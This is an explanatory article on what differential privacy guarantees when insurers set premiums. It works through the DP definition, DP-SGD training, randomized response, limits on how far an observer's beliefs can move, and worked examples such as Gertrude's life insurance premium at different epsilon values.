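# Does differential privacy protect people from harmful insurance and pricing decisions?

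## What differential privacy promises and how a model sets a price

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. A computation meets it when adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 with statistical releases such as census tables in mind, and engineers now also apply it to machine learning. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it. Many algorithms can satisfy the standard, some far more strictly than others, and sellers of DP software do not always describe their guarantees consistently. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for evaluating such claims, which include the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database.

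*Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009), an early explanation of DP, describes an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover someone. Dwork and Smith write that under DP, the presence or absence of that person's data would not significantly affect her chance of getting coverage. This is correct, but it only compares a database that includes her with one that leaves her out. It doesn't address how the insurer uses facts it already holds about her, such as her age or whether she smokes.

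### The definition

Exact statistics can reveal one person's data even when each statistic looks harmless. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, describe a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person and then announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can calculate the two payroll totals, subtract one from the other and find that the new hire earns $630,000. If the company had added random noise to each average, readers could not tell how much of the $5,000 rise came from the new hire and how much from the noise.

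DP turns this intuition into a requirement. A dataset D is a collection of records, say one row per policyholder. Two datasets are neighbouring when one of them equals the other plus a single record. A mechanism M is a randomized computation that takes in a dataset and returns an output, which could be a count, a table or all the parameters of a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

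Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the output is in S when the mechanism M runs on D. The dataset is fixed, and all the randomness comes from the mechanism. S can be any outcome someone might care about, such as "the model gives smokers in their sixties a chance of death above 2%". D and D′ can be swapped in the formula, so one record can neither raise nor lower the probability of an outcome by more than the stated amount.

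The privacy loss parameter ε (epsilon) sets the permitted ratio, e^ε, which is about 1.01 at ε = 0.01, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, which gives perfect privacy but no information. There is no agreed value for ε. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, suggest something between 1/1000 and 1, and Dwork and Smith call the choice "essentially a social question". Machine learning practice allows larger values. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give 10 as the usual ceiling in deep learning, and *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) reports deployments with ε as large as 20. At ε = 20 the permitted ratio is about 485 million, so the formal guarantee rules out very little, although it is a worst-case bound and a real attacker may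 learn much less.

The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small additive slack. With δ = 0 the guarantee is "pure" DP, or ε-DP. Most machine learning needs a positive δ because it relies on Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which occasionally produces an output whose probability ratio exceeds any fixed e^ε. δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, but the exact definition also weights each failure by how far the ratio exceeds e^ε. *The privacy loss random variable*, by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, explains this using a count with Gaussian noise of variance 3. The ratio exceeds 3 with a probability of about 0.054, but the required δ is only about 0.011.

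Some mechanisms fail much worse than that. One that publishes each record outright with probability δ would expose δ × n people on average over n records, so Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/n. For an insurer with a million policyholders, that means well under one in a million.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record, a choice known as the privacy unit. NIST's glossary entry for *unit of privacy* equates it with the choice of how to define neighbouring datasets. If a table has one row per insurance claim and the unit is a row, the stated ε covers each claim separately, and a customer with several claims gets a weaker guarantee. Under some definitions, neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record instead of its addition or removal. Ponomareva and colleagues treat a replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong for the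 same ε.

### Noise on a single count

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add noise to a count. Nissim and colleagues take a sample of 10,000 people, of whom 38 are HIV-positive. One person joining or leaving can change this count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity of the query. The Laplace mechanism publishes 38 + Y, where Y is a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, equals the sensitivity divided by ε, so at ε = 0.1 the scale is 10.

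Suppose Y is 4.2, so the published figure is 42.2. If one HIV-positive participant had stayed out of the study, the true count would have been 37 instead of 38. The probability density of publishing 42.2 is proportional to e^(−0.1 × 4.2) when the true count is 38 and to e^(−0.1 × 5.2) when it is 37. The ratio of the first to the second is e^0.1, or about 1.105. For published figures below 37 the ratio is inverted, and for figures between 37 and 38 it is closer to 1. Her participation therefore changes the probability density of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0. How much an observer's beliefs about her can change within this limit depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

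This protection makes published statistics less accurate. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 keeps the published count within about 30 of the truth 95% of the time, according to the error formula that Fioretto and colleagues derive. An error of 30 makes the published count close to useless when the true count is 38. But the noise does not grow with the dataset. In a sample of a million people with 3,800 cases, an error of 30 is less than 1% of the count. A company with many records can therefore use DP statistics to learn how a habit relates to mortality almost as precisely as it could from the exact figures. The designers of DP intended this, and it matters a good deal for pricing.

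### Reusing an output and repeating an analysis

A noisy count can come out negative or fractional. An analyst can round it or set negative values to zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, because anything done to the output without going back to the records satisfies the same ε and δ. This property is called post-processing. It holds because the result of a later step g falls in a given set exactly when the original output was one of the values that g sends there, and the definition already bounds the probability of that. If an analyst "corrects" the noisy count by checking it against the raw data, the guarantee no longer applies.

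Each further analysis of the same records adds to the privacy loss. Suppose one release satisfies DP with ε₁ and another, with its own independent noise, satisfies it with ε₂. The probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities, so the worst-case factors multiply to e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Under this rule, called basic composition, the εs add up, and so do the δs. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a heart disease study that publishes results at ε = 0.01 and later reuses its data for a paper on acid reflux at ε = 0.02, which brings the participants' total to 0.03.

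Without this bookkeeping the noise would be a weak defence because, as Dwork and Smith point out, someone could ask for the same count over and over and average the noise away. DP permits the repetition but adds the ε of each answer to a total. Under basic composition, a thousand answers at ε = 0.1 each bring the total to 100, which is too high for the bound to have any practical meaning.

### Training a model with DP

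Training a neural network uses the data thousands of times. For each example in a random batch, ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a change in each parameter would change the model's error on that example. It then moves the parameters a short way against the average gradient. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) changes this procedure in two places. It first clips each example's gradient g, shrinking it to length C if its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients before averaging, where σ is a chosen noise multiplier. Clipping limits how far any one example can move the model, just as one person could change the count by at most 1.

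An accounting procedure tracks the total privacy loss over all the training steps. Basic composition would greatly overstate this loss, so Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter method. For 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem available at the time gave 9.34. Post-processing preserves DP, so because the noisy gradients satisfy it, the finished parameters and any prediction computed from them also satisfy it with respect to the training records. This training method is called DP-SGD and is still current. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out the same clipping and noise formulas.

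### From a model to a premium

Suppose a life insurance policy pays $100,000 if the customer dies within the next year. Nissim and colleagues assume that the insurer charges this amount multiplied by its estimate of the customer's chance of dying that year. The premium is $1,000 if the estimate is 1% and $2,000 if it is 2%. Real premiums also have to cover expenses and profit, but this simple rule is useful because it converts any change in the insurer's estimate into dollars.

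The quote depends on three things. One is the set of training records D, which might describe past policyholders or the participants in a medical study: their ages, their habits, whether they died. Training turns these records into the parameters θ of a model. Another is the set of details x about the customer who wants the quote, for example that she is 65 and does not smoke. The model combines θ and x into a score p, the believed chance of death. The last is the pricing rule that turns the score into a premium. Here the rule is a plain multiplication, but an insurer could equally sort scores into price bands or refuse cover above some cut-off. In symbols:

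θ = M(D), p = f(θ, x), premium = $100,000 × p

DP training covers only the step from D to θ. If x and the pricing rule stay fixed, post-processing extends the guarantee to the premium, so adding or removing any one training record, including the customer's own if she has one, barely changes the probability of any particular quote. But even with a fixed model, the premium can change with x. If the customer smokes, her score might be 2% instead of 1% and her premium $2,000 instead of $1,000, and no choice of ε limits that difference.

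An insurer can satisfy DP and still charge smokers double. Suppose it ignores its records and uses a handwritten price list that charges smokers $2,000 and everyone else $1,000. No record influences the list, so it satisfies DP with ε = 0, the strictest possible value.

Researchers who study the privacy of model queries have described the same boundary. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the output of a model run on private data will generally still be sensitive. *Inference Privacy* (2024) proposes a separate guarantee for the data that a user submits to a model, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) argues that a defence confined to training cannot directly suppress what a prediction reveals about its input. Both proposals address the risk that someone who sees a prediction could infer the details behind it, which is a somewhat different worry from the premium itself. A life insurer doesn't need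 to infer those details, because the customer provided them on the application form.

Local DP adds the noise earlier, randomizing each person's data before anyone collects them. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) applies this to sensitive attributes in insurance data, so whoever fits the pricing model works from randomized values of those attributes. DP-SGD in its usual form instead assumes that a trusted party holds the raw records, and it protects people against those who later see the model or its outputs. When an insurer trains its own model, the insurer is that trusted party and can read every true value in the training records as well as on the form.

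## Plausible deniability and what an observer can still conclude

People often explain DP as giving plausible deniability, which means that an observer who sees the output cannot be certain whether a person's record was used or what it contained. The idea comes from survey research and is four decades older than DP.

### Randomized response

People asked about something embarrassing or illegal may refuse to answer or lie, which biases the survey. Stanley Warner's 1965 paper *Randomized Response* proposed that respondents randomize their answers so that even the interviewer does not learn the truth. In his design, each respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. The spinner points to group A with a known probability and otherwise to group B, and the respondent reports only whether it pointed to her own group.

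Suppose a survey asks people whether they smoke. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whether or not she smokes. A smoker then says yes with probability 3/4 and a non-smoker with probability 1/4, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent smokes.

The survey can still estimate the share of people who smoke. If that share is s, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + s/2, so an analyst can subtract 1/4 from the observed share and double the result. If 350 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is 20%. Warner calculates that when half the population belongs to the group being measured and answers are true three-quarters of the time, as with the coins, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 fully truthful answers.

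In modern terms this is local DP. Changing a respondent's true answer changes the probability of either reply by at most a factor of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

But an observer can still learn a good deal from a deniable answer. If 20% of people smoke, smokers who say yes make up 15% of all respondents (0.2 × 3/4) and non-smokers who say yes make up 20% (0.8 × 1/4). So 43% of the people who say yes are smokers (15/35). An observer who hears "yes" should more than double her estimate of the probability that the respondent smokes, from 20% to 43%.

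Talks on differential privacy often cite Warner's method as a classic precedent, but survey researchers were slow to use it. Anand Sarwate's *Dorfman, Warner, and the (false) stories we tell* points to a 2015 review that found only a handful of applied studies, the earliest from 1976.

### How far a belief can move

The same calculation gives a limit for any computation that satisfies ε-DP. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability p, the prior, that a certain woman's record is in the dataset. Let D be the dataset with her record and D⁻ the same dataset without it. After the observer sees an output y, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability, the posterior:

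posterior = p × Pr[M(D) = y] / (p × Pr[M(D) = y] + (1 − p) × Pr[M(D⁻) = y])

Dividing the top and bottom by Pr[M(D) = y] leaves an expression that depends on the output only through the ratio of Pr[M(D⁻) = y] to Pr[M(D) = y]. DP keeps that ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, and so

p / (p + (1 − p)e^ε) ≤ posterior ≤ p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε)

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits and also proves that any computation that keeps the posterior within them for every dataset, target and prior satisfies ε-DP. The limits are therefore equivalent to the definition of ε-DP.

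The output can multiply or divide the observer's odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 3 that factor is about 20, so even odds can become about 20 to 1.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest posterior from a 50% prior | Highest posterior from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

Some outputs reach these limits exactly. In the earlier example of a noisy HIV count, the published figure was 42.2 at ε = 0.1. An observer who knew of 37 cases and thought there was a 50% chance that one more HIV-positive person had taken part would raise that estimate to 52.5%.

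The posterior never reaches 100% at any finite ε, because (1 − p)e^−ε is above zero whenever p is below 1. A vendor whose product runs at ε = 8 can therefore truthfully promise that no observer will be certain. But an observer could reach odds of almost 3,000 to 1, and nobody would take a denial seriously at those odds.

What a person can deny also depends on how the neighbouring datasets differ. *DP4SQL* (Cascio, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a database tool that lets an organisation choose this difference for each table and column. A person can deny being in the data at all if neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, but can deny only what her record contains if they differ by replacing one. In the paper's example of a university database, staff names are public and salaries are private, so a professor could deny earning a particular salary but not working there. An insurer's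 customers are in much the same position, since the insurer knows who they are. The useful question for them is usually whether they can deny having a trait, and the limits above cover this if D is a list of the people who have that trait.

### Certainty, proof and probability

How much the remaining doubt protects a person depends on how certain the observer must be before acting. An observer who acts only on certainty can never act on the output of an ε-DP computation alone.

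Civil courts in common-law countries generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which lawyers often read as a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require much more, though there is no agreed figure. If a claim has a 1% probability before a DP output is released, the output can make it more likely than not only if ε exceeds ln 99, about 4.6, and can bring it to 95% only if ε is at least about 7.5. At ε = 1, the output alone would not bring the probability close to either level, so deniability can help a person defend herself against an accusation.

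An insurer can calculate an expected loss, and so a premium, without proof that a customer smokes. Take the earlier $100,000 life policy, with a yearly chance of death of 2% for smokers and 1% for everyone else. An insurer that thinks a customer is 20% likely to smoke will estimate her chance of death at 1.2% and charge $1,200. If it then obtains her "yes" from the coin-flip survey, it will raise the probability that she smokes to 43%, her estimated chance of death to 1.43% and her premium to about $1,430. She can still deny that she smokes, and more than half of the people in her position would be telling the truth. The insurer doesn't need to know which ones, because it covers its costs as long as its estimates are right on average over many customers.

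### Ratios, differences and a positive δ

Often nobody knows what an observer believed beforehand, so Kazan and colleagues give two limits that hold for every prior. The ratio of posterior to prior stays between e^−ε and e^ε. The two differ by at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 24 at ε = 1, 64 at ε = 3 and 96 at ε = 8.

The ratio and the difference can rank the same risks differently. Kazan and colleagues imagine that 10% of the population uses a technology company's services and that a DP system runs at ε = 1.8. An observer who starts out 10% confident that someone is a user can become 40% confident, a ratio of 4 and a rise of 30 points. An observer who starts at 50% can reach 86%, a ratio of only 1.7 but a rise of 36 points. The largest possible rise is 42 points, from 29% to 71%. The ratio approaches its maximum of e^ε, here about 6, only when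 the prior is close to zero. (Kazan and colleagues write at one point that the prior must be close to 1, but their formula implies the opposite.) Under the simple pricing rule, the difference is the better measure because each extra percentage point of belief adds the same number of dollars to the premium.

When δ is above zero, all of these limits can fail, and the probability of failure can exceed δ. Kazan and colleagues show that for any failure probability δ′ larger than δ, the limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ′ if ε is replaced by

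ε′ = ln((δ′e^ε + δ) / (δ′ − δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, ε′ is 1.86 if δ′ is two in a million, 1.14 if δ′ is ten in a million, and practically 1 if δ′ is one in a hundred. So the limits for pure DP are nearly correct for anyone willing to accept a small but not tiny chance of failure. In one of the paper's examples, employees answer a survey about whether they feel supported by their manager, who then sees noisy totals with ε = 0.1 and δ = one in ten million. If the manager initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular employee had answered no, the updated estimate will be between 48% and 52% with at least 99% probability. In the remaining cases the guarantee allows a larger change and, very rarely, certainty, so with a positive δ even the promise that no observer will ever be certain holds only with high probability.

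Repeated releases are a bigger practical concern. Kazan and colleagues consider an organisation that publishes daily statistics about the subscribers to a service, with a small daily privacy budget for each user. An observer who starts out 50% sure that someone subscribes, and who knows all the other subscribers, can be at most 83% sure after a week and 96% sure after a month. The limit passes 99% after 58 days. A real observer would probably learn much less, but the formal guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty.

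*Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such limits fail. Inclusion belief is the observer's probability that a given person is in the dataset, and "bounded" means that neighbouring datasets differ by one replaced record. Failures could in theory be more common here, because the observer doesn't know who would have been in the dataset instead, and each candidate adds some risk. Sørensen and colleagues simulated datasets of 90 people drawn from a population of 100 and released each one a million times with fresh Gaussian noise. For ε between 0.2 and 2, the limits failed about a hundredth as often as the theoretical ceiling of roughly 1.5% would allow. The population was tiny and δ was about 0.08, far larger than in any sensible deployment, so the exact ratio may not carry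 over. Even if failures are very rare, an observer's beliefs can still move as far as ε permits.

### Deniability for whistleblowers

Deniability could matter a great deal to people who risk retaliation. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) consider an employee who reports her company to an outside auditor in confidence. If the auditor soon inspects the company, and only a few people knew about the problem, management can guess who reported it. Richter and Kusner therefore have the auditor choose its targets partly at random. They require the full sequence of audits to satisfy DP with ε = 0 and a positive δ, so one report can change the probability of any set of audit sequences by at most δ.

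Richter and Kusner measure protection by how much the audits help the company guess whether a particular report exists. Without seeing any audits, a company that thinks there is a 30% chance the report exists would guess "no report" and be right 70% of the time. They prove that seeing the audits can raise the company's success rate by at most δ/2, whatever it believed at first. If one person files k reports, the limit for that person is k times as large.

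Warner's method works badly here. Applied to audits, it would have the auditor choose a company at random with some probability and otherwise choose the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner show that this raises the chance of picking the most-reported company by at most δ over purely random selection. With ten companies and δ = 0.1, that chance is at most 20%, compared with 10% for random selection. Their alternative keeps a noisy running count of reports for each company and audits the one with the highest count. In simulations it did substantially better at the same level of privacy.

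However, a limit on correct guesses is weaker than a limit on beliefs. Suppose a certain pattern of audits has an 11% chance of occurring if the employee reported the company and a 1% chance if she didn't, which is compatible with δ = 0.1. If the company had thought there was a 1% chance that she reported it, seeing the pattern should raise its estimate to 10%. Its best guess is still that she didn't, so by Richter and Kusner's measure it has gained nothing. But a manager might well treat an employee differently over a 10% suspicion, just as an insurer would charge for a 10% chance of a costly condition.

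### Absolute and relative risk

All of these limits apply to how much an observer's belief changes, but they don't determine what the observer ends up believing. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) distinguishes absolute from relative disclosure risk. Absolute disclosure risk is the probability that an intruder learns a respondent's sensitive information from a release, given what the intruder already knew. Relative disclosure risk is how much the intruder gains beyond that prior knowledge.

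In 2022, researchers led by the economist V. Joseph Hotz argued that relative risk is the wrong measure. They wrote that people care a great deal about a small increase when the probability of disclosure is already high, but may not mind a large relative increase if the probability stays low. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is tenfold but hardly matters to most people, while a rise from 80% to 90% multiplies the risk by only 1.125 and might matter a lot. The group called for a moratorium on differential privacy. After a reply led by Census Bureau researchers, Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues returned to the argument in *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment* (2024).

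That reply came from Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. They point out that a next-door neighbour may already be nearly sure of a family's race and marital status. A standard based on absolute risk would treat even a very noisy count of the national population as too dangerous to publish, although the neighbour would learn nothing from it. In 2010, 89% of Montana's population was "White Alone", so anyone who knows that a person lives there can guess her race with 89% accuracy. The same standard would require the Census Bureau to suppress that figure. Jarmin and colleagues compare this to medicine, where patients and doctors judge a treatment by how much it changes the chance of dying, not by the overall chance. They concede that a tenfold increase in risk matters less when the initial probability is tiny.

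The reply is convincing about what a data publisher should be responsible for, since a publisher cannot control what other people already know. It is less help to someone buying insurance, because an insurer who is already 90% sure that a customer smokes will charge nearly the full smoker's price even if a DP release adds nothing to that belief.

### Assumptions about the observer

The derivation of the belief limits treats Pr[M(D) = y] as the probability of the output if the woman took part, which is correct only if the observer already knows every other record. Most observers don't, so they also learn about everyone else from the output. Suppose nobody yet knew that smoking causes lung cancer. A large DP study could establish the link and raise an observer's estimate that a particular smoker will develop the disease from, say, 1% to 10%. This could happen at ε = 0.1, where the table above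 seems to allow a rise only to 1.1%, and it could happen even if the smoker had never taken part.

A limit on changes in belief must therefore exclude what the observer learns about people in general. Kazan and colleagues describe three ways of doing this. One is to assume a "strong adversary" who knows every record except the target's, so that only her record remains to be learned from the data. They use this assumption for their own results because they find it the easiest to explain. Another is to assume that people's records are independent, so that other people's data reveal nothing about hers. This assumption is unreasonable for data about relatives or a contagious disease, for example.

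The remaining approach, used by Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, compares two conclusions the same observer would draw about a woman called Jessie, rather than comparing one conclusion with the observer's prior. The first is based on the actual output, and the second on the output the analysis would have produced if someone had first replaced her record with an arbitrary one. A general finding, such as the link between smoking and cancer, affects both conclusions, so the difference between them reflects only the use of her record. The comparison works whatever the observer knows and however people's records are related.

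Kifer and colleagues also describe the guarantee as a limit on a statistical test of whether the analysis used Jessie's real record. If the observer accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the definition of ε-DP implies that the test will detect her record at most 5% × e^ε of the time. This limit is 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 13.6% at ε = 1.

Unlike the strong adversary, an insurer reading a medical study doesn't know the other participants' records, and it reads the study to learn the general pattern. Its belief about a customer can therefore change by much more than the limits in the table, and ε limits only the part of that change that comes from the customer's own record.

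## How much taking part can raise a person's premium

Someone deciding whether to join a medical study can't control what other participants reveal, but she can ask how much adding her own record might cost her. The designers of DP had this question in mind. Dwork (2006) wrote in *Differential Privacy* that joining a database should not substantially increase any risk to a person. The definition of DP implies a dollar limit on that increase, and this limit is the best argument that DP prevents harm.

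### A limit on expected cost

Let f(y) be what a person would lose if the analysis produced the output y. For a life insurance customer, it could be the premium her insurer would charge after reading y. As before, D includes her record and D⁻ leaves it out. If she takes part, her expected cost is the average of f(y) over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

E[f(M(D))] = Σ f(y) × Pr[M(D) = y]

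Under ε-DP, each of these probabilities is at most e^ε times what it would be without her record. If no f(y) is negative, putting in the larger probabilities cannot make the sum smaller, and so

E[f(M(D))] ≤ Σ f(y) × e^ε × Pr[M(D⁻) = y] = e^ε × E[f(M(D⁻))]

Her expected cost if she takes part is therefore at most e^ε times her expected cost if she stays out. Taking part can raise her expected cost by at most 1% at ε = 0.01, 10.5% at ε = 0.1 and 172% at ε = 1.

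f can measure anything, such as a premium, a lost salary or the price she puts on embarrassment. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) states the same result for benefits, that a change in one person's data multiplies the expected value of the outcome by at most about 1 + ε for every non-negative way of valuing outcomes. A data holder therefore doesn't have to guess which harms people fear. Dwork and Smith call DP an "ad omnia" guarantee for this reason, in contrast to ad hoc defences against particular attacks.

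The limit applies only to costs that are never negative. Suppose a study will either raise a woman's premium by $1,000 or lower it by $1,000, and the two are equally likely if she stays out. Her expected change is then zero, so the limit, e^ε times that amount, is also zero. But if she takes part at ε = 0.1, her record could make the increase almost 55% likely, for an expected loss of about $95. The limit fails for the change in her premium, although it does hold for the premium itself, which is never negative.

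### What the limit assumes

The derivation uses the same f with and without her record, so it assumes that the insurer would charge her the same for any given output whether or not she took part. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, express this by requiring that harmful events cannot "observe" her participation. In their example of the condition failing, an observer knows that a study enrolled either only cancer patients or only healthy people, and also knows that John Doe took part. Any useful count of the cancer patients, however private, will show which kind of study it was and therefore whether he has cancer. His own record barely affected the count, and the harm comes from the observer knowing that he enrolled, which ε doesn't cover. The limit does hold if the observer would have believed he enrolled even if he hadn't,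 because he would then have faced the same suspicion without taking part.

The insurer must also not get her raw record by another route. *Designing Access with Differential Privacy* (Wood, Altman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attacks that use a system's intended outputs from attacks that break into it. DP generally doesn't protect against break-ins, so the data holder also needs encryption and access controls.

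An insurer can meet part of this condition with its own data by deleting the records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case* (2025) describes an unnamed insurance company that regularly computes DP summaries of its customer data to keep its actuarial tables accurate, then permanently deletes the underlying records. Until the deletion, the insurer holds every record and could price from it directly, so the limit matters only afterwards. The insurer must also choose ε and the list of statistics before deleting the records, since it can't go back to them. The Future of Privacy Forum considers an overly high ε the main privacy risk, especially if managers care more about accuracy than protection, but doesn't report what value the company uses.

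A large ε can make the limit worthless in practice. Hsu and colleagues construct a mechanism that publishes a targeted person's record 99% of the time if she is in the database, and otherwise publishes one of a million possible records at random. This mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy with ε = 14.

A positive δ adds a further term. Hsu and colleagues prove that the expected cost with her record is then at most

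e^ε × E[f(M(D⁻))] + δW

where W is the highest cost that any output could cause. Some outputs may now exceed the e^ε limit, but the definition allows a total excess probability of at most δ, and none of those outputs can cost more than W. With a $100,000 life policy priced as before, the premium cannot exceed the payout, so a δ of one in a million adds at most ten cents to the expected premium. At δ = 0.001 it would add up to $100.

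### Gertrude's premium

Nissim and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with Gertrude, a 65-year-old who holds a $100,000 life insurance policy. Based on actuarial tables, her chance of dying in the next year is 1%, so her premium is $1,000. She is thinking of joining a medical study but worries that its tests will show she is prone to strokes and that her insurer will find out.

If she stays out of the study, it still shows that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Her insurer, which knows she drinks coffee, raises its estimate of her chance of dying to 2% and her premium to $2,000.

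If she joins, the tests might lead the researchers to conclude that she has a 50% chance of dying from a stroke within the year. An insurer that saw this result could raise her premium from $2,000 to more than $50,000. But the researchers publish only a DP summary with ε = 0.01. Nissim and colleagues calculate that the insurer's estimate of her risk can then rise from 2% to at most 2.02% (2% × 1.01), which would add at most $20 to her premium.

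Multiplying by 1 + ε is a good approximation only when ε is small. For larger values, the earlier formula for updating odds gives the exact ceiling, here starting from 2%:

| ε | Highest estimate of her chance of dying | Highest premium | Most that her record can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02% | $2,020 | $20 |
| 0.1 | 2.21% | $2,206 | $206 |
| 1 | 5.26% | $5,260 | $3,260 |
| 3 | 29.1% | $29,100 | $27,100 |
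| 8 | 98.4% | $98,400 | $96,400 |

When ε exceeds about 3.9, the ceiling on her premium passes $50,000, and the guarantee no longer rules out the premium she would pay if the insurer read her test results. Companies do train models with ε this high.

The limit on expected cost gives similar figures when ε is small, but they are limits on the average premium over the random noise. For the $2,000 premium, the limit is $2,020 at ε = 0.01 and about $5,440 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is almost $6 million, which is absurd for a policy that pays out $100,000. The odds formula avoids this because a probability cannot exceed 100%. It also applies to each possible output, not just to the average.

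The table also assumes that replacing Gertrude's bad test result with a good one changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If the guarantee covers only adding or removing one record, a replacement counts as two changes and the factor is e^(2ε). The most her record can add is then about $40 at ε = 0.01 and $11,100 at ε = 1.

### Ceilings and forecasts

These figures are ceilings, not predictions of what Gertrude will pay. Nissim and colleagues stress that her participation may not raise the insurer's estimate at all, or may raise it by less than the ceiling. Because the noise is random, her record could also make the published results look more reassuring.

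How close the insurer gets to the ceiling depends heavily on what else it knows. Suppose the study publishes a count of participants with a certain test result at ε = 8, which adds very little noise. The insurer doesn't know the other participants' results, and its estimate of their total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. If the published count is 40 higher than the insurer expected, the odds that Gertrude is one of the people counted rise by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with the formal ceiling of 2,981. An insurer that already knew everyone else's result could come much closer to that ceiling.

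These ceilings are still useful to Gertrude because she can calculate them without knowing how the insurer sets premiums. She doesn't know beforehand what the study will find, but the guarantee applies to every possible baseline. If the findings alone would lead the insurer to a 3% estimate and a $3,000 premium, her record can add at most about $30 at ε = 0.01. Joining may be worthwhile if the researchers pay her more than that, or if she values the test results enough.

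If she also lets the researchers reuse her data for the acid reflux paper at ε = 0.02, the total ε becomes 0.03. With the same 3% baseline, Nissim and colleagues put the highest estimate at 3.09%, so the two papers together can add at most about $90 to her premium, $60 of it from the second paper. A hundred analyses at ε = 0.01 each would bring the total to 1 under basic composition. With the 2% baseline, they could together add as much as $3,260, although each alone could add only $20.

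All of this assumes that the researchers keep her raw record safe. If it leaked, her premium would rise from $2,000 to $50,000 or more, so even a one in 2,400 chance of a leak would cost her about $20 on average. In a study with a very small ε and poor security, the risk to her from a leak could easily be greater than the risk from the published results.

### Choosing ε from the cost of harm

Gertrude takes ε as given and asks whether the risk is acceptable. Hsu and colleagues turn this around and ask which values of ε a study can afford. They assume that the study will take place in any case and that people will join only if the payment covers the most their expected cost could rise. If E is the cost a person expects when she stays out, the payment has to be (e^ε − 1) × E. A study with N participants and a budget B must therefore satisfy

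(e^ε − 1) × E × N ≤ B

A smaller ε makes each participant cheaper, but it also means more noise, so the study needs more participants to be accurate. Suppose the researchers want to estimate what share of a population has some trait, with an error above T no more than a fraction α of the time. Hsu and colleagues show that this condition is sufficient:

2e^(−NT²/12) + e^(−TNε/2) ≤ α

The first term limits the risk that the sample is unrepresentative, and the second limits the risk that the noise is too large. Any pair of ε and N that meets the accuracy condition within the budget works. If no pair does, the researchers need a larger budget, a lower accuracy target or a better method.

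In the paper's main example, T and α are both 0.05 and the budget is $30,000. A study with about 20,000 participants and ε = 0.0083 would be accurate enough, and the researchers could afford to pay the participants if E is no more than about $182.

Hsu and colleagues then consider smokers who fear that their health insurer will find out about their habit. They assume that smokers pay an average of $1,274 a year more in premiums than non-smokers, and that there is a 20% chance the insurer will conclude that a person smokes even if she stays out of the study, perhaps because someone sees her smoking in the street. E is therefore 20% of $1,274, or $254.80. At ε = 0.0083, each person would need only about $2.13 in compensation, but paying 20,000 people would cost around $42,000. They searched numerically and found no other combination that fits the budget, so the study is not feasible.

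A study of anonymous social media accounts is feasible, even though being identified could cost a participant $100,000. Hsu and colleagues put the chance of being identified without the study at one in 100,000, so the expected cost E is $1 and the payment is less than a cent. Differential privacy limits the factor by which a probability can rise, so it allows a much larger absolute increase for harms that are already likely. This kind of protection is among the weakest for smoking, which insurers are already likely to learn about because it is hard to hide and they commonly ask about it.

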